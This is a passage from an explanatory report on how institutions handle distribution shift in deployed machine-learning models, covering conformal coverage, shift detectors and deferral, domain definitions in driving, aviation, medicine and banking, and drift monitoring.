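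Real coverage will often be far better than that, because many differences between scanners don't affect whether the model is right. For a language model calibrated on school mathematics problems, *C-GRPO* found coverage well above the bound even on graduate-level science questions. The bound is correct but usually too loose to support a decision. It also concerns inputs and answers together, so comparing images alone can show that the guarantee is weak but not that it is strong.

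Some methods adjust the threshold for the new data. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, use the model's own guesses in place of the missing labels. This reduced the loss of coverage but made the prediction sets larger. In the screening example, a larger set contains both "healthy" and "disease", so the patient goes to a reviewer. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) makes a similar point about engineering, where a guarantee is of limited use once the intervals are too wide to inform a decision.

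### Repairing the guarantee with weights

If only the mix of inputs has changed, the institution can restore the guarantee by giving more weight to old cases of the kinds that are now more common. Each old case gets the density ratio $w(x) = P_{use}(x)/P_{train}(x)$, the same weight as in the earlier method for estimating accuracy without labels, and the threshold $\hat{q}$ is the lowest value that satisfies

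$$\sum_{i:\, s_i \leq \hat{q}} w(x_i) \;\geq\; (1-\alpha)\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i) + w(x_{new})\right]$$

With all the weights equal to 1, this is the ordinary conformal rule.

Suppose 20% of 1,000 earlier patients had dense breasts, compared with 40% of women at the new site. At the old threshold, the prediction sets missed the true answer for 17% of the earlier patients with dense breasts and 2% of the others, or 5% overall. Weighting the earlier patients to match the new site's mix raises the estimated miss rate to 8%, and the service can raise the threshold until the estimate is back to 5%.

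As *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) points out, weighting of this sort still needs pure covariate shift and old examples of every kind of new input. When there are few old examples, the method gets less precise. A common measure of how many unweighted cases the weighted ones are worth is

$$n_{eff} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w(x_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2}$$

In the example, the 1,000 weighted patients have an effective sample size of 800. If only 20 of them had dense breasts, it would be about 120. If none did, the ratio for a new patient with dense breasts would be infinite, no threshold would satisfy the rule, and her prediction set would contain both answers. Her case would go to a reviewer, which is safe, but the model would contribute nothing to the decision.

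The institution also has to estimate the ratio. It can train a classifier to tell new inputs from old ones, using equal numbers of each. If the classifier gives an input a probability $d$ of being new, the ratio is $d/(1-d)$. The ratio is 9 when $d$ is 90% and 99 when $d$ is 99%, so a modest error in the classifier can change a weight elevenfold. The correction therefore depends on the classifier's probabilities being well calibrated.

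Label shift needs different weights, based on how common each answer has become. If $P(y|x)$ changes, no weights based on the inputs will work. Suppose the images look the same as before, but patients with a stated risk of 1% now have a true risk of 6%. Every weight is 1, so the threshold stays the same, even though the answer "healthy" is now wrong six times as often for these patients.

Detecting this requires new labels, though not many if the change is large. Suppose the service follows up 100 such patients and raises an alarm if it finds at least four cases of disease. The alarm would go off about 85% of the time if the true risk were 6%, and about 2% of the time if it were still 1%.

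### What a shift detector can learn

Instead of correcting the probabilities, an institution can try to recognise unfamiliar inputs and send them to a fallback. A common shift detector uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features $z$ are from the training average $\mu$, taking into account how the features normally vary together, as described by their covariance matrix $\Sigma$:

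$$d^2(x) = (z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)$$

The developer might set the cut-off at a distance that 5% of the training inputs exceed. If 1% of future inputs are unfamiliar and the detector catches 80% of those, out of 10,000 inputs it flags 80 unfamiliar ones and about 495 familiar ones, so only 14% of the flags are correct.

A better detector could improve these figures, but only up to a point, because familiar and unfamiliar inputs often overlap. For any detector that judges one input at a time,

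$$\text{false-alarm rate} + \text{miss rate} \geq 1 - d_{TV}$$

where $d_{TV}$ is now the distance between the old and new distributions of inputs. If it is 0.3, a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate must miss at least 65% of the inputs from the new source. More training data can't change this. Looking at many inputs together can help, since a slight darkening may be obvious across 1,000 images and invisible in any one of them.

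Detectors are also limited because developers don't know what the unfamiliar inputs will look like. A useful detector has to accept most familiar inputs, and a future shift may consist entirely of inputs that resemble the ones it accepts. Ovadia and colleagues note that some detectors rely on a known set of unfamiliar examples. These detectors may work well on similar inputs but aren't guaranteed to work on other kinds. How well developers can train a detector therefore depends on what they can safely assume about future shifts.

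In medical imaging, outlier detectors can miss unfamiliar inputs and may also flag familiar ones. *Picking the Right Image to Classify* (2026) describes valid skin photographs, sent to remote dermatologists, that were taken in an unfamiliar way. Outlier detectors don't flag them, but the model misclassifies them. *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift* (2026) warns that detectors may also flag difficult but familiar cases as unfamiliar.

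A model can classify an input correctly even when the input is rightly flagged as unfamiliar. An odd photograph of a ship can be easy to classify, while a typical cat may be hard to tell from a dog. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) measured how far each CIFAR-10 image was from the average features of its predicted class and used this distance to rank the model's errors. The ranking score was 0.822, compared with 0.923 for ordinary confidence, and combining distance with two confidence measures gave 0.881. With 250 labelled images and a 5% error limit, the distance score could not certify any threshold. The experiment used one network, a very simple distance measure and no shifted data, so distance may be more useful after a shift. But when inputs are familiar, distance is a poor substitute for confidence. A flag is better understood as a sign that the institution lacks evidence about the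 model's error rate on that kind of input.

### A river model at ten new stations

Yu and colleagues tested what happens when a detector triggers a fallback. Their fixed river-temperature model was trained on data collected before 2011 at one site on the Columbia River. It was right on 92.7% of 1,208 days at that site from 2015 onwards. They set a penalty of 100 for a miss, 3 for a false alarm and 1 for a review. On these familiar days, Chow's rule averaged a penalty of 0.416 a day, compared with 0.567 for the richer risk model.

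They then applied the model to ten other river stations, where it was wrong on between 33.6% and 82.8% of days. A detector based on the Mahalanobis distance flagged any day further from the average than 95% of the training days, and the policy assigned each flagged prediction at least a 50% chance of being wrong. Acting on a flagged prediction of "cool" therefore had an expected cost of at least 50, and acting on "warm" at least 1.5. Both exceed the cost of a perfect review, so the policy sent every flagged day to the reviewer.

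The detector flagged every day at every station, so the policy sent every day to review, at a cost of exactly 1 a day. If reviewers never made mistakes, this policy had the lowest cost at eight of the ten stations. A learning-to-defer method had a lower cost at the other two, on the Clearwater and Snake rivers. Chow's rule sent only 8.2% to 35.6% of days to review and never had the lowest cost, probably because the model still assigned high confidence to many of its wrong answers.

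This result supports having a fallback, but it is only modest evidence for the detector, because an operator who knew that the station was new could have made the same decision without any statistics. The detector has the advantage of working automatically, from the first day and without local labels. But it did not help choose which days to review, which matters when reviewers are scarce. Yu and colleagues also required each policy to send exactly half of the days to reviewers who were right 95% of the time. The average daily cost was 1.773 with the detector, 1.778 with Chow's rule and 1.865 for the model without any review.

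An error rate can be a poor measure of harm, as that last figure shows. The model was wrong on at least a third of days at every station, and a miss cost 100, so an average cost of 1.865 is possible only if misses occurred on fewer than 1% of days. Almost all the errors must have been false alarms, and several stations had no warm days during the season. On its home river, the unreviewed model made far fewer errors but had a higher average cost, about 2.6 a day.

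It also shows how much depends on the assumption of perfect reviewers. If reviewers are right 95% of the time and a share $p$ of days are warm, reviewing every day costs

$$1 + 0.05\,[100p + 3(1-p)]$$

Across the ten stations, this would exceed 1.865 if more than about 15% of days were warm. Reviewing everything could then cost more than trusting a model that was wrong most of the time, because each miss by the reviewers also costs 100.

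On the home river, reviewers had to be right 93.05% of the time to break even on accuracy alone. In simulations with the richer risk model, reviewers who were right 90% of the time lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%, and reviewers who were right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%. The model did slightly better on the days it deferred than on all days together because the rule was designed to reduce cost. It deferred a predicted cool day if the risk of error was above 1%, but a predicted warm day only if the risk was above 33%, so reviewers received many days that the model would have got right. At the new stations, the model was right on at most 66.4% of days, so having reviewers check every day would have raised accuracy if they were right more often than that.

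This preprint is better evidence about how the decision works than about what any river agency should do. Its costs were illustrative, and its reviewers were simulated and as likely to make mistakes on easy days as on hard ones. The task was also quite easy under familiar conditions, where a simple model that used only the month was right on 94.1% of days, more often than the model under study.

### Retinal images from other hospitals

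The ranking of errors sometimes worsens much less after a shift than it did on the rivers. In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, Maganti (2026) trained a network to mark blood vessels in retinal photographs and give each pixel an uncertainty score. Accuracy was measured by the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and true vessels divided by the sum of their areas, so 1 is perfect. On two collections of photographs from elsewhere, one of children, the Dice score fell from 0.791 to about 0.73. The error-ranking score barely changed, going from 0.850 to 0.846 on one collection and 0.835 on the other.

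The likely reason is that the model made similar mistakes on every collection. It tended to go wrong at the edges of vessels and on very thin ones, and its uncertainty was high in the same places. The ranking was slightly worse on both new collections, so Maganti goes too far in concluding that the uncertainty signal is most reliable on unfamiliar data. The test sets were small, with 20 to 28 images each.

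The results for blurred and noisy images are less reassuring. The Dice score fell from 0.764 to 0.517 under a mild disturbance and to 0.186, a drop of about three-quarters, under a strong one. The ranking score fell from 0.765 to 0.648 under the mild disturbance and 0.655 under the strong one. The 14% drop in the ranking score under the strong disturbance understates the loss, because a useless ranking scores 0.5, not 0. Measured from 0.5, the ranking lost more than 40% of its value under either disturbance.

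The effect on deferral was larger still. On clean images, sending the most uncertain pixels to a person reduced the error rate among the rest by 45.6%. Under the mild disturbance, a slight blur, the reduction was only 7.9%. If the rule deferred a quarter of the pixels, as in the main experiment, it caught about 59% of the wrong pixels on clean images and 31% on slightly blurred ones, compared with 25% for picking pixels at random. Under the strong disturbance, the reduction recovered to 25.0%, but by then the vessel maps were too poor to use.

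Maganti suggests checking the ranking score on a small labelled sample and, if it falls below about 0.70, flagging whole images instead of single pixels. The mild disturbance would already have triggered that switch. Both methods would miss some errors, because the model sometimes labels a thin vessel as background with low uncertainty. A clinic would find these errors only by also checking some of the accepted images.

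## How do institutions define the uses a model supports?

Uncertainty scores won't catch every error a model makes on retinal photographs, so a clinic must also decide in advance which patients and cameras it will use the model with. Staff must be able to apply that decision without looking inside the model, so institutions define supported uses by conditions people can check, such as rain, age, camera type or kind of loan. Driving, aviation, medicine and banking differ in who sets these limits, how much evidence must support them and how easily someone can extend them.

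### Driving: a list of conditions

An automated vehicle's operational design domain (ODD) usually covers roads, places, speeds, weather and times of day. A shuttle's ODD might allow mapped streets in one district, speeds up to 50 km/h, daylight and light rain. The shuttle should not drive itself in any other conditions, and if the rain gets heavier during a journey, it has to hand over to a driver or stop safely. The rain limit is therefore of little use unless the shuttle can measure how heavy the rain is.

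In the EU, the ODD forms part of type approval, in which an authority approves a vehicle design before the manufacturer sells vehicles built to it. Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 created the first European type-approval framework for automated driving systems. Eriksson (2026) explains in *A Laboratory on the Road* that the regulation departs from older vehicle rules by using ODDs to limit where the systems may drive, testing the whole system's behaviour in scenarios instead of inspecting how components work, and relying more on road tests and on surveillance after sale.

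An inspector can test a brake in a laboratory and be fairly sure how it will perform on the road, but nobody can do that for an automated driving system. Eriksson argues that type approval never resolves this uncertainty. Regulators and manufacturers keep adjusting the rules and the technology after the vehicles go on sale, so members of the public become subjects in a continuing experiment.

Much of this seems unavoidable, because no manufacturer can drive enough miles before approval to compare its cars' death rate with that of human drivers. Society also lets newly qualified drivers finish learning on public roads. Eriksson's criticism is stronger as a point about consent, because a pedestrian has not agreed to take part. A narrow ODD helps by limiting the experiment to people who use a few streets, and the authority can allow more streets as evidence accumulates. But the people on those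 first streets still bear most of the early risk without having chosen it.

China may have adopted a stricter format. *自动驾驶汽车的设计运行条件具体指什么？* ("What exactly are the design operating conditions of an automated car?"), by the motoring account 车圈寻访社 (2026), reports that the national standard GB/T 45312-2025 makes manufacturers declare each listed condition "allowed" or "not allowed". If a condition is allowed, the system must keep recognising it and drive normally. If it is not allowed, the system must refuse to start or exit safely. The list reportedly includes the driver's attention and seat belt, the health of the vehicle's sensors, and graded weather conditions, such as visibility between 200 and 500 metres. These details are unconfirmed because the summary is self-published. The "T" in the standard's name also marks it as recommended, so it would bind manufacturers only if another rule made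 it compulsory.

If the report is right, a manufacturer must say whether gravel and potholes are allowed. But an answer for each condition doesn't settle what happens when several occur together. Twenty conditions that can each be present or absent form about a million combinations. A manufacturer that answers "allowed" for darkness, rain and worn lane markings has apparently allowed all three at once, even if its engineers only tested them separately.

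### Aviation: evidence for every part of the domain

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has done more than the other authorities to connect the written boundary to the data. Its March 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, covers models that stay frozen after approval. Level 1 systems assist people, and Level 2 systems can act automatically while overseen by a person who can override them.

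EASA asks for two descriptions of operating conditions. The operational domain covers the whole system, and the operational design domain (ODD) refines it for the part that contains the model. For a system that guides landings by camera, the operational domain might include daytime approaches in good visibility, and the ODD would add image properties such as brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. The ODD's ranges can be narrower than the operational domain's if the model works well only in better weather. They can occasionally be wider, because training on a wider range can improve performance within the narrower one.

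The permitted range for one parameter can also depend on another. For example, the maximum distance from the runway could shrink as visibility falls. A list with a separate range for each parameter can't express this. EASA also wants specialists to check that the list of parameters is correct and complete, and it expects developers to make detecting OOD inputs a system requirement.

The data then have to be complete and representative. A complete data set has enough examples from every part of the ODD, and a representative one has them in roughly the proportions that occur in use. If 2% of landings take place in haze, a test set with equal numbers of hazy and clear landings could be complete but not representative. Developers need complete data to find weak spots and representative data to estimate the overall error rate.

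Developers can check completeness by dividing each parameter's range into intervals and counting the examples in every combination of intervals. EASA acknowledges that developers rarely have reliable information about how conditions are distributed and that the assessment usually needs a lot of expert judgement. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) criticizes EASA for giving developers no further guidance on how to define the two domains.

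Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, propose a stricter measure. Engineers first combine related parameters, where they can do so without hiding a difference that matters for safety. They then remove combinations that are physically impossible or irrelevant to safety, divide the remaining space into intervals and calculate

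$$r = \frac{\text{combinations that contain at least one test case}}{\text{combinations that remain}}$$

Coverage is sufficient only if $r = 1$. Otherwise, the method lists the empty combinations and the engineers create tests for them.

Stefani and colleagues applied their method to VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid other aircraft. They divided the difference in altitude into 100 intervals, each aircraft's vertical speed into 32 and the time to closest approach into 60. These four variables alone give 100 × 32 × 32 × 60, or about 6.1 million, combinations. They had 1.97 million recorded states from earlier work, enough to cover less than a third of the combinations even if no two states fell in the same one. Many combinations can't lead to a collision, such as those with a large difference in altitude a few seconds before the aircraft pass. The researchers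 report that their method cut the space by roughly 60% without losing any combination that matters for safety.

The measure depends heavily on the choice of intervals. If an engineer left the other aircraft's vertical speed undivided, only 192,000 combinations would remain, and the same data might well cover them all. But a test set that covered them would count as complete even if the other aircraft always flew level. Finer intervals make the evidence more informative but require far more data.

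A single test case is also weak evidence about its combination. If the system gives the right advice in one independent case, the formula for failure-free tests still puts the 95% upper bound on its error rate there at 95%. A combination counts as covered even when the advice was wrong, because the ratio includes all test cases, not only the successful ones. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that coverage is necessary for correct behaviour but does not guarantee it. The measure is most useful for showing engineers where they have no evidence.

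EASA is now turning its guidance into rules. In November 2025 it published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act. AVweb reported in September 2026 that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to individual areas of aviation.

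EASA (2026) also released a proposed third issue of the concept paper in June and took comments until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and Level 3 systems, which may operate with no person present. Neither the proposed rules nor the new concept paper is final. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the pilots' association ECA objects to any suggestion that calling a system "AI" justifies less control or understanding of it. Coverage tests don't fully answer that objection, since engineers can cover every combination without knowing why the model gives its advice.

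### Medicine: patients, users and equipment

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a system that screens for diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina caused by diabetes). It was the first authorised system of its kind to give a screening result without a specialist interpreting the image. Staff at a primary-care clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software recommends either a referral to an eye specialist or another screening in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor to analyse, it gives no result.

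The original authorisation covered adults aged 22 or over with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy. Clinics had to use the Topcon NW400 camera. The FDA also advised against screening patients this way if they were pregnant, had persistent vision loss, or had previously had laser treatment, surgery or injections in the eye. A nurse can check all of this in a few minutes by asking the patient and looking at the camera.

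The evidence came from 900 patients at ten primary-care sites. The system gave the correct result for 87.4% of patients with more than mild retinopathy and 89.5% of the others. These figures support using it within those limits, but they don't show where it would start to fail. A 21-year-old's retina is hardly different from a 22-year-old's, and another good camera might have worked just as well. Such limits mostly reflect where someone has collected evidence. They give staff a rule they can follow, but exclude some patients whom the model could have screened accurately.

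The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) recommends what manufacturers should tell the agency and their customers. An application should describe the intended users, their training, the setting, how the output will affect care, and the compatible devices and imaging protocols. A hospital should be able to tell from this description whether its own camera and staff fall within the intended use.

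The FDA also wants the labelling to describe the data used to develop and test the model, including their sources, sample sizes and study sites. Manufacturers should report performance with confidence intervals and break it down by patient characteristics, site and data-collection equipment. The breakdown would help to reveal groups for which the model performs poorly, at least those large enough to measure. If users can choose a threshold, the labelling should give the performance at each setting.

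Manufacturers should disclose known limitations, even those too minor for a formal warning. The FDA gives the example of training data with only a few patients who had a rare form of a disease. A doctor who knows this can be more cautious when the model suggests that form. But a manufacturer can't disclose limitations it doesn't know about, and it may never have tested the new scanner that a hospital buys next year.

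The January 2025 document is a draft marked as not for implementation, so manufacturers need to check for a final version before relying on its details. Even a final version would consist mostly of recommendations. The legal limits for a particular device come from its authorisation and from device and labelling regulations.

### Banking: the decision the model supports

American banks define for themselves which uses a model supports. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators published *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), which replaced guidance from 2011 (SR 11-7). The new guidance covers conventional statistical and machine-learning models but not generative AI.

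Under the guidance, development should begin with a clear statement of the model's purpose, which then informs the choice of data, methods and tests. Suppose a bank builds a model to predict mortgage defaults, and a manager wants to use it for restaurant loans. Its mortgage predictions may be excellent, but the bank has no evidence yet about how well it predicts defaults on restaurant loans. The regulators point out that even a sound, accurate model can create high risk if someone misapplies it.

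They don't prohibit the manager's plan, but they recommend that the bank consider further analysis of the new use and its limitations, and review whether its existing controls are adequate. A bank can extend a model's purpose by itself, whereas a manufacturer generally needs an authority's approval to add night driving to a vehicle's ODD.

How closely a bank checks a model should depend on how much is at stake. A model that affects a large portfolio or helps the bank meet a regulatory requirement deserves closer attention than one that ranks marketing leads. Two banks could therefore reasonably apply very different levels of scrutiny to the same model.

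To validate a model, reviewers examine its design and assumptions, compare its predictions with real outcomes, and monitor its performance in use. The results can change which uses the model supports. If reviewers find that the mortgage model underestimates defaults among self-employed borrowers, the bank can exclude those borrowers or correct the model. Validation normally comes before first use, but the regulators accept that an urgent business need may justify using a model earlier, with extra attention to its limitations and with controls such as restricted use or closer monitoring.

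A bank that sets, enforces and extends the limits on how its models are used has an obvious conflict of interest. The guidance recommends "effective challenge", meaning critical review by experts who are independent enough to be objective and senior enough to get things changed. This is sensible, but the guidance is not enforceable, and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it. They can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or violations of the law. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

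A boundary based on purpose can also fail to account for distribution shift. If a recession doubles the default rate, a bank that uses its mortgage model on mortgages is still using it as intended, even though the model may be seriously wrong. Banks have to rely on validation and monitoring to know when to stop using it.

| Field | What the boundary describes | Who writes it | What it takes to extend it |
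|---|---|---|---|
| Driving (EU) | Roads, places, speeds, weather and times of day | The manufacturer, subject to type approval | Approval of the change |
| Aviation (EASA's guidance) | Operating conditions and properties of the model's inputs | The applicant, with expert review | Evidence that the data cover the added conditions |
| Medicine (US) | Patients, users, setting and equipment | The manufacturer, subject to FDA authorisation | Usually a new submission, unless the FDA has approved a plan for the change |
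| Banking (US) | The decision the model supports | The bank | The bank's own analysis and review |

### A permitted photograph that is out of distribution

Institutions choose the conditions for a supported use partly because people can check them, but a model responds to whatever patterns it learned. In an invented example, a regulator authorises an eye-screening model for adults who have diabetes and no previous diagnosis of eye disease, using photographs from one specific camera model. A 58-year-old patient meets every condition, a trained nurse takes the photograph, and the image is sharp.

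The camera's manufacturer recently switched to a sensor from another supplier but kept the camera's name. The new sensor leaves tiny dark specks that look like early bleeding in the retina. The training data contained no photographs with these specks, so the patient's photograph is out of distribution. The nurse can't know this, because the camera has the right name on its label and her checklist doesn't include the sensor supplier.

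Let $W$ mean that a case meets every written condition, and let $z$ be a feature that nobody listed, here the sensor. The error rate for permitted cases is

$$P(\text{error}|W) = \sum_z P(\text{error}|W,z)\,P(z|W)$$

The written boundary guarantees $W$ but doesn't control $P(z|W)$, the mix of sensors among permitted cases. Suppose the model wrongly refers 10% of healthy patients photographed with the old sensor and 40% of those photographed with the new one. If 1% of the healthy patients in the validation study had the new sensor, the study would measure a false-alarm rate of about

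$$0.99 \times 10\% + 0.01 \times 40\% = 10.3\%$$

A clinic that bought its camera this year would have a rate of 40%. The reported figure is wrong for this clinic by a factor of about four, even though the study was accurate and the clinic has followed every instruction.

Once someone discovers the cause, the manufacturer can add the sensor version to the list of conditions. Many boundaries probably grow this way, one incident at a time. But a longer list protects patients only from features that someone has already noticed. The right list also depends on the model. A retrained model might be unaffected by the specks but fail on something else, and its developer could keep the same written boundary without realising this.

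Even a listed condition can mean different things to different organizations. The FDA's draft gives the example of a hospital and a manufacturer that both record a patient's "sex", but one means sex at birth and the other means what the patient reports. A computer would accept the data because they appear to match, but for some patients the model would receive different information from what it was trained to use.

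### When every value is within its range

A case can also be out of distribution because of an unusual combination of listed features. Suppose the ODD allows a photograph's brightness and contrast to be up to two standard deviations from their averages. In the training data the two rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.95. A photograph with brightness 1.5 standard deviations above average and contrast 1.5 below is comfortably within both limits. Its squared Mahalanobis distance from the training average is

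$$d^2 = \frac{z_1^2 - 2\rho z_1 z_2 + z_2^2}{1-\rho^2} = \frac{2.25 + 4.275 + 2.25}{0.0975} = 90$$

so $d$ is about 9.5. If the training data are roughly normal, 95% of the photographs lie within a distance of about 2.4, and practically none would be as far away as this one.

The two written limits define a square, but 95% of the training photographs fall within a narrow ellipse along its diagonal. This ellipse covers at most about 37% of the square. The limits also permit using the model in the rest of the square, where there is very little training data to support its use.

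EASA's approach can solve this problem. An engineer who divides brightness and contrast into a grid of intervals will find that no photographs combine extreme values of both, and can then collect more photographs or make the permitted contrast depend on the brightness. This doesn't work for the new sensor. The grid has no axis for a feature that nobody listed, so coverage can reach 100% even if every photograph in the test set comes from an old sensor.

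Differences between sites can sometimes reveal such a feature before anyone knows what it is. Suppose a manufacturer tests the model on 90 healthy patients at each of ten clinics, all under the same written conditions, and the false-alarm rate is about 10% at nine of them and 30% at the tenth. If the true rate were 10% everywhere, the standard error at one clinic would be

$$\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9 / 90} \approx 3.2 \text{ percentage points}$$

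The tenth clinic's result is more than six standard errors too high, so chance is a very poor explanation. The manufacturer can then compare cameras, staff and patients until it identifies the sensor as the cause. This is a strong argument for the FDA's recommendation to report results by site and equipment. Such reporting can reveal the effect of an unlisted feature only if at least one test site has that feature, so a manufacturer should choose sites that differ as much as the intended use allows.

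### Could the data define the boundary instead?

An institution could try to avoid the problem by defining the boundary statistically, for example by permitting any photograph whose Mahalanobis distance from the training data is below 2.4. This would catch the odd combination of brightness and contrast, and also the new sensor if the specks change the features used to calculate the distance. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) describes a similar approach, which uses the data to divide up the domain.

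But a hospital manager can't use a distance of 2.4 to decide which camera to buy, and a doctor can't use it to tell a patient whether she is eligible. Staff might learn only after the appointment that the software had rejected her photograph. Two photographs could also look identical to a regulator and fall on opposite sides of the limit.

It seems better to use written conditions to choose which patients and equipment the system is used with, and a detector to check individual inputs. In its guidance, EASA expects developers to monitor whether the system is within its operational design domain and to detect out-of-distribution data. The two methods fail in different ways, so each can catch some of what the other misses, but neither can catch pure concept shift.

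The detector also needs a fallback. If it rejects a photograph, the nurse needs to know whether to take another one, refer the patient or call the manufacturer. If the cause is the new sensor, a second photograph will have the same specks, so repeatedly retaking it would waste the patient's time. A written instruction to refer the patient after two rejections would avoid this.

### Who answers for use beyond the boundary?

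Responsibility is easiest to assign when someone knowingly uses a system outside its limits. American doctors may generally use an authorised device outside its indications if they judge this to be good care, and they are responsible for that judgement, but the manufacturer may not promote such a use. If a doctor screened a 19-year-old with a system authorised for adults over 22 and it missed the disease, the first question would be whether a reasonable doctor would have relied on it.

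A warning in the manual doesn't necessarily protect the manufacturer. The EU's AI Act will require organisations to follow the instructions for high-risk systems, but it will also require providers to consider foreseeable misuse. A company that knows clinics often connect the wrong camera could make its software reject images from that camera. This usually costs little and would prevent far more errors than another paragraph in the manual.

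In driving, the system itself is supposed to enforce the boundary. If a shuttle keeps driving itself into heavy rain that its ODD excludes, blaming the passenger makes little sense. According to the Chinese account, manufacturers are responsible for traffic violations while a system that drives itself under certain conditions is active, and they use the list of allowed conditions to declare what they accept responsibility for. This gives a manufacturer a good reason to mark a condition "not allowed" when it is unsure. It could also encourage limits so narrow that the system keeps handing control back to the driver, who is then responsible for the hardest parts of the journey.

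In aviation, EASA's 2024 guidance leaves accountability with the person who uses a Level 1 or Level 2 system. This is defensible because that person can override the system, as long as they have enough time and information to do so. It is much harder to defend for Level 3 systems, where there may be nobody to intervene. EASA (2026), in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, suggests that authorities ask applicants who remains responsible in such cases and what the system should not be used for, but it does not propose a general answer.

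Under the US guidance, banks remain responsible for managing the risks of their models, including those they buy. A vendor may refuse to reveal its code or training data, but the bank should still validate the product and monitor its results. Customers and regulators therefore always know whom to approach. But the bank may be answerable for a weakness that only the vendor could have found, and a small bank may have little power to demand more information.

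Responsibility is harder to assign in the case of the patient photographed with the new sensor, because nobody went beyond the written boundary. The clinic followed its instructions, the developer tested the model under the conditions that the regulator accepted, and the camera manufacturer may not have known that anyone relied on the exact pattern of noise in its images. It would be unfair to blame the nurse for a condition that was not on her list. The developer seems best placed to take responsibility, since it chose the conditions, has the training data and can collect results from many clinics. But it can act only if it learns about the change, and the clinic may be the first to notice that referrals have quadrupled.

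Contracts can close part of this gap before anyone is harmed. A hospital could require the camera manufacturer to report changes to sensors and image processing, and require the developer to say within a fixed period whether it has tested the model on the new version of the camera. Until the developer answers, the hospital can treat the new version as outside the model's supported uses and send patients photographed with it to an eye specialist.

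## What happens when a system in service leaves its supported range?

The eye clinic whose camera has the new sensor is still within its written limits, so its staff can find the problem only by watching what the model does. Suppose the clinic screens 50 people a week and used to refer 18% of them, or about nine. With the new sensor it refers about 45%. A manager who counts referrals every Friday has a good chance of noticing in the first week if someone has already decided how many are too many.

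The manager might set a warning level of 15 referrals a week, which starts an investigation, and a stop level of 19, at which the clinic suspends the model and sends its photographs to a specialist. If nothing has changed, chance will produce a warning once or twice a year and a stop about once in 28 years. With the new sensor, each week has an 87% chance of reaching the stop level. A manager who chose the levels after seeing the numbers could easily explain away 22 referrals as an unusually sick group of patients.

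Somebody also needs the authority to act. *High Time for Pathology AI* (Yousef, Attia and colleagues, 2026) proposes that laboratories set warning and stop thresholds in advance, have named clinical and technical owners approve the launch, and keep a plan for returning to an earlier version. Nobody has formally validated this scheme, but most of it is cheap. It seems sensible to make stopping the model easier than restarting it. For example, the nurse on duty could suspend it for the day, but only the named owners could switch it back on, once they know the cause.

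### Inputs, outputs and outcomes

Staff can check a model's inputs before it makes a prediction, and the most useful checks may be simple ones for missing or late data. In the four hospital systems that Kopanitsa followed, missing and late data tracked the decline in calibration much more closely than changes in the patients did. For the model that predicted deterioration on the wards, a rise of one standard deviation in missing inputs was associated with a fall of 0.42 standard deviations in the calibration slope. The figure for a change in patient demographics was 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. The gaps were mostly in recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and nursing records.

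These are correlations from one organisation, so they don't show that filling the gaps would restore calibration. But a hospital can easily count missing blood-pressure readings every hour, and a sudden rise is worth investigating even if the model's performance hasn't dropped yet.

Outputs are available almost as quickly. The eye clinic can count referrals without waiting for diagnoses, but the count would also rise if a campaign brought in patients with neglected diabetes. Only outcomes show directly whether the model is making more mistakes, and they come last. In Kopanitsa's study, confirmation took 3 to 14 days for sepsis and up to 30 days for a model that predicted outcomes from scans.

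### How long it takes to notice that errors have doubled

Take the hospital group that reads 100,000 scans a year and accepts serious errors on 2% of them. After a shift, its model makes serious errors on 4%. The group checks a random sample of scans against the true answers. It will accept a 5% chance of a false alarm, and it wants an 80% chance of detecting the doubling. The number of labelled scans it needs is roughly

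$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.02 \times 0.98} + 0.842\sqrt{0.04 \times 0.96}}{0.04 - 0.02}\right)^2 \approx 390$$

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to 5% and 80%. Such a sample would contain about eight errors if nothing had changed and 16 if the rate had doubled, so the group would raise the alarm at 13.

At ten labelled scans a week, this takes 39 weeks, or about nine months. During that time the model makes about 1,500 serious errors beyond the number the group was prepared to accept. If each true answer also takes eight weeks to arrive, the alarm comes after nearly eleven months.

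The group can shorten the wait by paying for more labels. Suppose each label requires a £30 expert check and a serious error does £1,000 of harm. Another 100 labels a week would cost about £156,000 a year and cut the wait from 39 weeks to under four. If the errors did double, this would prevent about £1.4 million of harm, so the extra labels pay for themselves if the chance of such a doubling is above roughly 11% a year. Ten labels a week looks like too few for a model this busy, though it might be reasonable for one that reads 2,000 scans a year.

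Large declines are much easier to detect. If the error rate jumped from 2% to 10%, about 40 labelled cases would be enough to detect the change, and even at ten a week, collecting them would take only a month. When labels arrive slowly, it is mainly moderate declines that go unnoticed, and in a busy service a moderate decline can harm many people.

### Tests that allow a look every week

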